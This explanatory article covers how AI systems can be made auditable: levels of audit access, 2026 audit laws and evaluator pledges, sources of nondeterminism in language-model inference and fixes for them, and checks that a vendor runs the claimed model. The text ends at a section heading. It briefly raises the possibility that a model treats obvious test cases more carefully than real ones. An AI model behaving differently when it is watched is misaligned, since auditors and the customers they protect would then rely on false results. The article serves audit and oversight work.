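# Designing AI systems that can be audited: reproducibility, provenance and behaviour under inspection

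## What an auditor needs from an AI system

An audit of an AI system is a structured, evidence-based examination of the system against stated claims or rules, by people who can report what they find. A system is auditable when its features and records let an audit reach a well-founded conclusion. The practice borrows from accounting, where outside firms check companies' books using standards and training that took decades to establish. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) found little comparable for AI, where developers document their work unevenly and auditors lack common tools and metrics.

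An audit differs from an evaluation, which measures what a system can do or tends to do, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. Auditors use evaluations as evidence to reach a finding on a claim. An audit also differs from an explanation, which describes why a system produced a particular output. Verma and colleagues argue that outsiders can check a system against a standard even if nobody can explain its inner workings, provided that documents, traceable data and logs exist. Explanations alone do not make a system auditable. A language model will give fluent reasons for a decision on request, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that those reasons tend not to match the reasoning that produced the decision.

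### Four questions about a loan assistant

Suppose a bank builds an assistant that reads loan applications and recommends that a loan officer approve, refuse or further investigate each one. The bank rents the underlying language model from a developer. The bank's software sends each application, with a page of instructions, to the developer's servers, which return a recommendation. The bank claims that it uses a particular model, that it has tested the assistant for fairness, and that a person makes every final decision. An auditor checking these claims has four questions to ask.

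1. Is this the system that the bank described? The bank ran its fairness tests on one version of the model. The developer may since have switched to a newer version, or to a compressed copy that costs less to run, under the same product name.
2. How did its makers produce it? If the training data included old lending decisions, the model may have learned an old pattern of refusals. The auditor wants to know what data went in (some laws now oblige developers to disclose part of this), which earlier model the developer started from, and whether the training records describe the training that took place.
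3. What did it do? An applicant whom the bank refused in March complains in September. Somebody has to recover what the application contained, which instructions and which model version were in use, what the assistant recommended, and whether the officer changed it.
4. Would it behave the same if nobody were looking? The auditor submits 500 invented applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, and finds equal treatment. The result carries over to real customers only if the model does not handle obvious test cases more carefully than genuine ones.

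A bad answer to one question can make a good answer to another less useful. An auditor learns little from the fairness result if the model that passed is not the one serving customers, and even a perfect log of recommendations cannot show why the model favours some outcomes over others.

### Models, tokens and hashes

A language model consists of weights, which are learned numbers (billions of them in large models), and a program that runs them. The weights stay fixed after training unless someone trains the model further, so two parties with the same weights and program have the same model. As the model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input.

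The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or a part of a long one. At each step it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The program converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice spreads beyond the favourite. If token i has logit z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

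p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Say that only two tokens are in contention, "approve" with a logit of 2 and "refuse" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%; at 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. At temperature zero, by convention, the program simply takes the token with the highest logit. At any higher setting it draws at random, and the seed, a number that fixes the program's pseudo-random choices, allows somebody to repeat the draw. An auditor who submits the same application twice and gets two different recommendations may be seeing nothing more than chance.

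A developer can use a cryptographic hash function to commit to a model's weights without revealing them. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash under a sound modern function. Once the developer has published the hash of its weights, it cannot later present different weights as the original ones.

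A Merkle tree does the same for a large collection. The bank hashes each loan record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single value remains, which it publishes. To prove that one record belongs to the collection, the bank gives the auditor the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path to the published value. For a million records the path takes about 20 hashes, and the auditor sees no other customer's file.

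A digital signature ties a record to whoever issued it. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Neither hashes nor signatures make a record true. A bank can hash and sign a false log, and the checks will then show only that the bank has not changed it since.

### Who audits

Internal teams have the most access and can correct a product before release. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders trust internal teams' findings less, partly because companies rarely publish them.

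Contracted outsiders are firms and nonprofits that a developer invites to examine its AI systems. One example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and decided which of it METR could disclose.

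Regulators can examine systems themselves or appoint others to do it. Under the EU's AI Act, member states designate independent "notified bodies" to assess certain high-risk systems, including face recognition. The Act also requires logs to be kept. Some auditors act without being invited. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, examined COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour.

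The loan assistant is awkward for all of them because two companies hold the evidence. The bank can show an auditor its own files but not the developer's, and its rental contract may give it no right to request them.

### Levels of access

An auditor's conclusions depend on how much of the system the auditor can access. Casper and colleagues sorted access into levels, taking the names of the first levels from software testing and adding two terms of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

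| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test sets; attack the system with hand-written inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | Use those values to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers | Attack with gradients, study activations, train the model further |
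| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | Check the data and the methods; aim tests at what the developer missed |

In this table, gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would shift the output. Outside-the-box access complements the other levels rather than ranking above them. Even with the full weights, auditors need documents to find out whose lending decisions the model learned from, but they can't run tests without access to the model.

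An auditor who can only query a language model cannot try every possible input, so the audit can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. The choice of queries also affects the result, and a developer who knows the tests can patch the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it.

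With white-box access, an auditor can also use gradient methods to find harmful inputs that look like gibberish and that no person would think to type. Further training on a few examples can bring back abilities that the developer had tried to remove. Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries alone can only produce answers that look even-handed, but an auditor with access to activations can train a simple classifier to read the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander. The bank's auditor could try the same with applicants' ethnicity. A failed classifier is not proof, since a better one might succeed, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

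The paper is a survey and an argument and reports no experiments, though researchers have since tested what each level of access reveals. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and stands to gain from deeper access. The paper's more modest conclusion, that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, seems hard to dispute, because readers cannot interpret the findings without knowing this.

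*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, work whatever the system's internal design, and carry less risk than stronger access. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. But the second also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong, because it assumes that the auditor is querying the same model that customers use and that the model behaves the same way in tests and in service, both of which an auditor has to check.

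*AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a commenter in a government consultation who proposed a demanding standard for documentation. Developers would keep everything they need to retrain the model: the dataset, the architecture, the training settings and schedule, the starting weights and the seed. Commenters also wanted developers to keep records after a system is retired, for three years in one proposal and at least seven in another.

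### Secrecy and security

Developers object that wider access endangers trade secrets and public safety. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. The first is an interface that runs auditors' analyses on the developer's servers. In one variant, auditors build their tests on a mock model and dataset, then submit them to run on the real ones. The interface must be designed carefully, because some outputs that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, might let someone reconstruct the weights. Auditors who need more freedom can work on site, as the International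 Atomic Energy Agency's 300-odd inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Legal protections would follow the model of financial auditing, with confidentiality clauses and statutory rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think these measures together could reduce the risk to roughly that posed by a developer's own employees. They also admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure, and that without outside legal backing, developers may find auditors harder to discipline than staff.

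These safeguards do more to prevent theft than to solve the problem of what can be published. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Yet a judgement of risk may depend on that same information. In a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with such negotiations described this conflict as a source of disputes and redactions. Even when an on-site auditor can see the withheld information, the public still has to trust the auditor's account of it.

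### Laws and pledges of 2026

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The audit requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year, but it does not start until January 1, 2028. Auditors will check whether a developer complies with the safety framework it wrote for itself. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that private auditors would be making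 highly subjective judgements without national standards, in testimony reported in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

California's AB 1405, signed on September 9, 2026, regulates AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only auditors registered with the state may conduct audits of AI controls that state law requires. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for ten years. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to commission an audit, though under SB 813 a court may take an audit into account if someone sues over harm from a model. An executive order of September 18 brings the registry forward to 2027 (Mondaq gives both May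 1 and December 1 as the deadline). SB 1119 does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is not legally binding. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules,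 but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, pledging to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These pledges are also voluntary. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risk.

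The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower. Four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) each examine an agreed topic; Apollo's team of six has four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and the published terms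 seem to support that conclusion. For example, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

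## Getting the same output twice

The bank's loan assistant often gives different recommendations for the same application, even when the temperature is zero and nobody has changed the model, the instructions or the software between runs. Setting the temperature to zero should remove chance from a language model's answers, so the recommendation should be the same each time.

This variation makes auditing harder. An auditor investigating the refused applicant's complaint in September wants to rerun the March application and get the March recommendation. If answers can vary even when the model stays the same, a different recommendation is also poor evidence that the developer has switched models. Engineers call a system reproducible when a second run under stated conditions gives the same result, either bit for bit or within a stated tolerance. Those who work on this problem mostly aim for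 a bit-for-bit match.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers such as logits in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent to place the decimal point. After every addition the machine rounds the result to fit. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and rounds to the nearest:

(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240

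On the first line, 1234 rounds down to 1230 twice, so both 4s are lost. On the second, the 4s are added together first, and 1238 rounds up to 1240. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the total.

Real machines keep more digits than this, but sometimes only a few more. Developers often run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three significant decimal digits, because shorter numbers save memory and time. FP32, a 32-bit format, holds about seven. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, note that BF16 rounds 1.00012 to 1. When they added 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders, the BF16 totals differed and the FP32 totals agreed.

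Most of a language model's computing is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a sum of thousands of products.

### How a busy server changes an answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that differences in timing between the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) cannot be the main reason outputs vary. Most language models run on GPUs, which have many cores working at once. If each core added its share to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would vary at random. Yuan and colleagues give an explanation along these lines, which is a common one. But the kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) that a language model needs for answering almost never let the cores' finishing order decide the order of addition. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly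 the same bits each time, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would answer them identically.

To use the hardware efficiently, a server in live use processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server at the time. Kernels divide the work differently at different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. With one request in the batch, the kernel gives each core half of the sum, so the GPU computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to give each core whole sums, so a single core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two groupings can round differently, as in the example with 1230.

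The rounding differences pass from layer to layer until they reach the logits. They usually don't change the output, because one token is much more likely than the rest. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift can reverse their order. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs chose different words at temperature zero. The gap in the first run corresponds to 0.125 in logits, which is exactly the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step might account for it.

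From that point the two texts diverge, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, one at a time and then again on a loaded server. The paired answers, each 512 tokens long, typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. Once a pair had diverged, it seldom matched again.

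Thinking Machines measured the effect on a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. With the company's fix, all 1,000 answers were identical.

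That difference matters little in a biography, but if "approve" and "refuse" are nearly tied for a borderline applicant, the recommendation can depend on how many other people are using the developer's servers at that moment. An auditor who submits two applications that differ only in the name, and gets different answers, should resubmit both several times before concluding that the name caused the difference. Thinking Machines says that CPUs and Google's TPUs have the same problem, so switching hardware would not remove it.

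### Keeping the order fixed

Thinking Machines' remedy is to make every kernel batch-invariant, so that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests share the batch. Zhao and colleagues state the property formally. Let F_n be a kernel that processes a batch X of n requests, and let F_n(X)_i be its result for request x_i. The kernel is batch-invariant if

x_i = x'_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j

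for all batches X and X', all sizes n and m, and all positions i and j. In other words, identical requests get identical results in any company. Thinking Machines had to change three operations, because these are the ones that add up long rows of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the average of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token to one core, which computes the whole sum of squares. When there are few tokens, an ordinary kernel splits each sum among cores that would otherwise be idle. The batch-invariant kernel leaves those cores idle, which loses little time because small batches finish quickly.

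A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the table of results into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. Depending on the batch size, ordinary libraries change the tile size, the hardware instruction or the way they split each sum. Thinking Machines compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size. Its kernel ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library.

Attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones, is harder to make reproducible. A server first reads the prompt, many tokens at once (prefill), and then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). It stores intermediate results for processed tokens in the KV cache. Some kernels process cached and new tokens separately, which changes how the tokens are grouped. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached and 48 new tokens take up five blocks when processed separately (three cached, two new) but four when processed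 together. Thinking Machines therefore adds the new tokens' results to the cache before computing attention, so that all tokens are processed the same way.

Long texts bring a further difficulty, because the kernel has to split the sum over earlier tokens among several cores to finish in reasonable time. The usual method chooses the number of parts that will keep the cores busy, so the number changes with the server's load. It might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250, then use a different number when the server is busier. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the parts instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

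The fix makes the server slower. On one GPU with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests for answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. They took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. The improved version therefore took 62% longer than the default, which is a 38% drop in throughput. The 20% figure covers only matrix multiplication and understates the slowdown for a whole model.

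Others have measured larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues found Thinking Machines' matrix kernel 63% slower than cuBLAS at peak speed on their GPU. They also found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, another open-source serving program, cut throughput by 24% to 36% when processing requests in bulk. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Both teams were promoting alternatives, but Thinking Machines' own test also showed a considerable slowdown.

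Above temperature zero, the server also has to repeat the random draw. A fixed seed does not guarantee this, because the usual sampling routine can assign random numbers differently when the batch changes. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a hash function to compute a random number g_i for each token i from the seed. It then picks the token with the largest value of z_i / T + g_i, where z_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. If the g_i follow a Gumbel distribution, this method selects each token with exactly the right probability, and the same seed and logits always produce the same token.

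### Hardware and test scores

Fixing the batch problem on one machine does not ensure that different machines produce the same output. Yuan and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, NeurIPS) ran four open models at temperature zero under 12 set-ups, which combined two types of NVIDIA GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

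| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline figure of 9% is a standard deviation across 12 runs, so the best and worst runs were at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so nine points amounts to fewer than three problems, and on the 500 problems of MATH500 the same model varied by about one point. The figure also pools all 12 set-ups, so it does not isolate the effect of batch size.

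The top two models in the table are reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give them more chances to diverge. On AIME'24, the length of their answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across set-ups. An auditor who compares two such models on a small test, with one run each, could easily mistake a difference between servers for a difference between models. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero.

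FP32 takes twice the memory of BF16. The team's compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. This shrinks the rounding errors, but the order of addition still depends on the vendor's library and varies between GPUs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested LayerCast's method on seven matrix multiplications and three generations of NVIDIA GPU. No multiplication gave the same bits on all three. The differences were tiny, so the chosen tokens would usually still match, but this is not guaranteed.

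Their own system, ReproFuse, sets the order from the matrix dimensions alone and uses only arithmetic instructions whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit. With ReproFuse, the results of all seven multiplications matched on all three GPUs, and whole models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. ReproFuse leaves attention and normalisation to the serving program, so the guarantee does not cover them.

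Cooper and colleagues also found that some variation came from the prompt. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions, so the prompt changed when a test ran past midnight. That change alone made up to 37.6% of answers differ between GPUs. An auditor should compare the full text the model received in each run before suspecting the arithmetic.

### Cheaper ways to repeat an answer

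Repeatability does not require full batch invariance. Most ordinary kernels already give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Gond et al. and Zhao et al. therefore keep the fast kernels and control the batch sizes those kernels receive.

LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, checks answers after generating them. The server first generates a few dozen tokens as usual, in whatever batch is convenient. It then replays them through the same model in a pass of fixed size, so that numbers are always added in the same order. It releases the tokens up to the first mismatch, substitutes the replay's token there, discards the rest and resumes generating. It also overwrites the KV cache with the replay's values, since leftover rounding differences could otherwise change a later token. Longer checks use the GPU more efficiently but waste more work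 when they fail. The server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with 32-token checks and 46% with 256-token checks. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests in one pass.

LLM-42 does the extra work of making answers repeatable only for the requests that need it. In one test, 11 requests ran together and only one needed a repeatable answer. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens a second, compared with 931 in its ordinary mode and 911 with LLM-42. LLM-42 therefore suits an auditor whose test queries are a small share of a busy server's traffic.

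CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, makes outputs repeatable by fixing batch sizes in advance. The server processes each prompt separately, then generates all answers in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, with a single active request, padding the batch to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than that mode. CoRun therefore suits large test runs that keep the server full and require every answer to be repeatable.

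Zhao and colleagues ran a fairly small test of their CoRun guarantee. For each of three models, they compared 32 prompts run alone and then in a batch of 32, generating at most eight tokens per prompt. Outputs can diverge much later than that, as Thinking Machines' Feynman answers did at token 103. However, the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which catches differences too small to change a word.

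The two teams disagree about LLM-42's speed. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, even when every request had to be repeatable. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request had to be repeatable. In their tests, LLM-42 also had to discard 45% of tokens on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. A small rounding difference can change which parts a token goes to, which may explain the discarded tokens. The teams used different models, loads and baselines, and neither result shows how LLM-42 would perform elsewhere.

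EigenAI is a commercial system built so that strangers can rerun a disputed answer and compare the bytes. It requires every participant to use the same GPU model, drivers and software, with custom kernels that add in a set order (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026, *EigenAI*). The company reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs matched exactly, with 1.8% more latency. No outputs matched between an H100 and an older A100. The team varied batch size, the main cause of mismatches, by only 20% either way, which is a mild test, and all these figures are the company's own. The engineers also traced some mismatches to faulty memory chips, and now require error-correcting memory.

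DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model without relying on a single slow design. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, describe two attention kernels used to generate answers. The first processes each text on a single core and runs when there are enough texts to keep the cores busy. When there are too few, the server uses the second, which splits each text across several cores. Both kernels add numbers in the same order, so the output is identical to the bit whichever one the server uses.

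| Approach | How it makes answers repeatable | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch-invariant kernels | One order of addition for every batch size | 62% more time in Thinking Machines' test |
| LLM-42 | Replays tokens in a fixed-size pass, redoes mismatches | About 2% of throughput with one such request in 11; rises with their share |
| CoRun | Reads prompts singly, writes answers in padded batches | Faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when busy, slower when nearly idle |
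| EigenAI | Identical GPUs and software, custom kernels | 1.8% more latency (company figure); no match across GPU types |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Two attention kernels that add in the same order | A second matching kernel to write and maintain |

A server can also record the size of each batch, so that an auditor can recompute an answer later under the same conditions.

### A definition, and a test of the products

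vLLM and SGLang now offer "deterministic" or "batch-invariant" modes that anyone can switch on. Qin and colleagues observed that nobody had defined what such a mode should guarantee for the server as a whole, and proposed a definition.

Fix a configuration W, consisting of the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. As the server answers a request r during a run T, it produces a series of pairs, each made up of the full set of logits and the chosen token. Call this series view_r(T). The system is deterministic if, for any two runs T1 and T2 under W, and any two requests r1 and r2 with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (which includes the seed),

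view_r1(T1) ⪯ view_r2(T2) or view_r2(T2) ⪯ view_r1(T1)

where A ⪯ B means that A matches the beginning of B bit for bit. The definition allows one series to be shorter because one run may have stopped earlier. It covers logits as well as words, so two runs that print the same text can still fail.

Other users' requests are not the only thing that can vary. A server may process a long prompt in pieces whose size depends on the load. It may reuse cached results from an earlier request that began with the same words. The same token may also go through the prefill kernels one time and the decode kernels another, for example when a finished answer is fed back to the model. Qin and colleagues tested all of these in the deterministic modes of both programs, using two attention kernels, FA3 and Triton, and two small open models, Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Google's Gemma3-4B. The table shows how many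 pairs of logits matched exactly.

| Model and mode | Batch size (of 296) | Prompt in pieces (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Cached beginning (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, vLLM with FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama, vLLM with Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama, SGLang with FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama, SGLang with Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma, vLLM with FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
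| Gemma, vLLM with Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma, SGLang with FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma, SGLang with Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

On Llama, three of the four modes passed every test, and the fourth almost completely failed the test comparing prefill with decode. On Gemma, all four modes failed every test, including the one that varied batch size, which the modes are designed to handle.

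Qin and colleagues found the causes of some of the failures. Gemma restricts some of its attention to a window of nearby tokens. The FA3 kernel uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to apply the window, and the result changes how it divides the work for every text in the batch. SGLang's Triton kernels use different numerical methods for prefill and decode, so their outputs were unlikely to match.

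These tests were strict. The prompts were random strings of tokens, and a mismatch in one bit of one logit counted as a failure, although most such mismatches would not change a word. Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch need not be a bug. Still, an auditor cannot rely on the name of a setting. Somebody has to test the mode with the developer's model and kernels, in the way the auditor intends to use it. For instance, an auditor who wants to check logits by feeding a recorded answer back to the model depends on the result in the prefill and decode column.

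The team also built a serving program, Vosti, to satisfy the definition. It chooses its kernels once, based on the model and the hardware, and never changes them in response to load. It reuses a cached result only after checking that the earlier tokens are identical. Software tools checked a mathematical proof that neither scheduling nor caching can alter a request's logits. The proof for the main program is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 lines of working code. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

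In a simulated session with long conversations, Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones. It runs on only one GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly.

### What identical outputs leave open

A deterministic system can be wrong every time. In an extreme case given by Qin and colleagues, a server returns zero for every logit and always picks the first token in the vocabulary, yet still meets their definition of determinism. If the loan assistant misreads monthly income as annual income, a deterministic server will repeat the mistake whenever it receives the same input.

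The definition also applies only to identical prompts. It does not limit how much the answer can change when an applicant writes "self-employed" instead of "freelance", or when the template inserts tomorrow's date. An auditor has to test this by varying the prompt. Repeatable outputs help because any change in the answer must then come from the change in the prompt.

Repeatability can hide how close a decision was. On an ordinary server, a borderline applicant might get "approve" on some attempts and "refuse" on others, which reveals that the case was close. A deterministic server gives the same answer every time, so a hundred identical refusals look like a firm judgement. To see how narrow the margin was, the auditor needs the logits or a set of runs at a higher temperature.

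## Checking which model produced an answer

The bank tested one model for fairness, so its auditor needs to know that the developer's server still runs that model, with the right software and settings. In two cases from 2025, servers produced worse results than the model they were supposed to run, without anyone cheating.

### Kimi K2 and Claude

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and other companies run copies and sell access to them. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the model's performance varied between vendors, and customers had no easy way to check it. The company's first test mainly checked tool calls, which are structured requests from a model for other software to do something, such as fetch a record. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot's finding that some vendors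 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference copy on this measure.

Moonshot AI's later *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many bad scores to wrong settings for temperature and for top-p, a filter that removes the least likely tokens. But Moonshot also found a large gap between its own service and others on one benchmark, and tests of various vendors found such gaps to be widespread. Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it benefits from doubts about its competitors. Still, honest mistakes could explain much of the gap. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the published weights on vLLM and getting far worse results than Moonshot's own service, which had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error.

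Moonshot now has six tests for vendors and has published five of them. The full set takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. One test uses mathematics problems with long answers, because faults in the KV cache and damage from compression may not show up in short ones. A vendor that passes performs about as well as Moonshot's own service on those tests, but could still be running slightly different weights.

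Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs on the company's own servers that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

- From August 5, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company spread its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
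- From August 25, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- In late August, new code exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most likely token from consideration, but only at certain batch sizes.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. Its regular tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. The second and third bugs were in the software that picks tokens. Checking a signature on the model file would not have revealed them, so an auditor has to examine the server's output.

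### Replaying an answer with Token-DiFR

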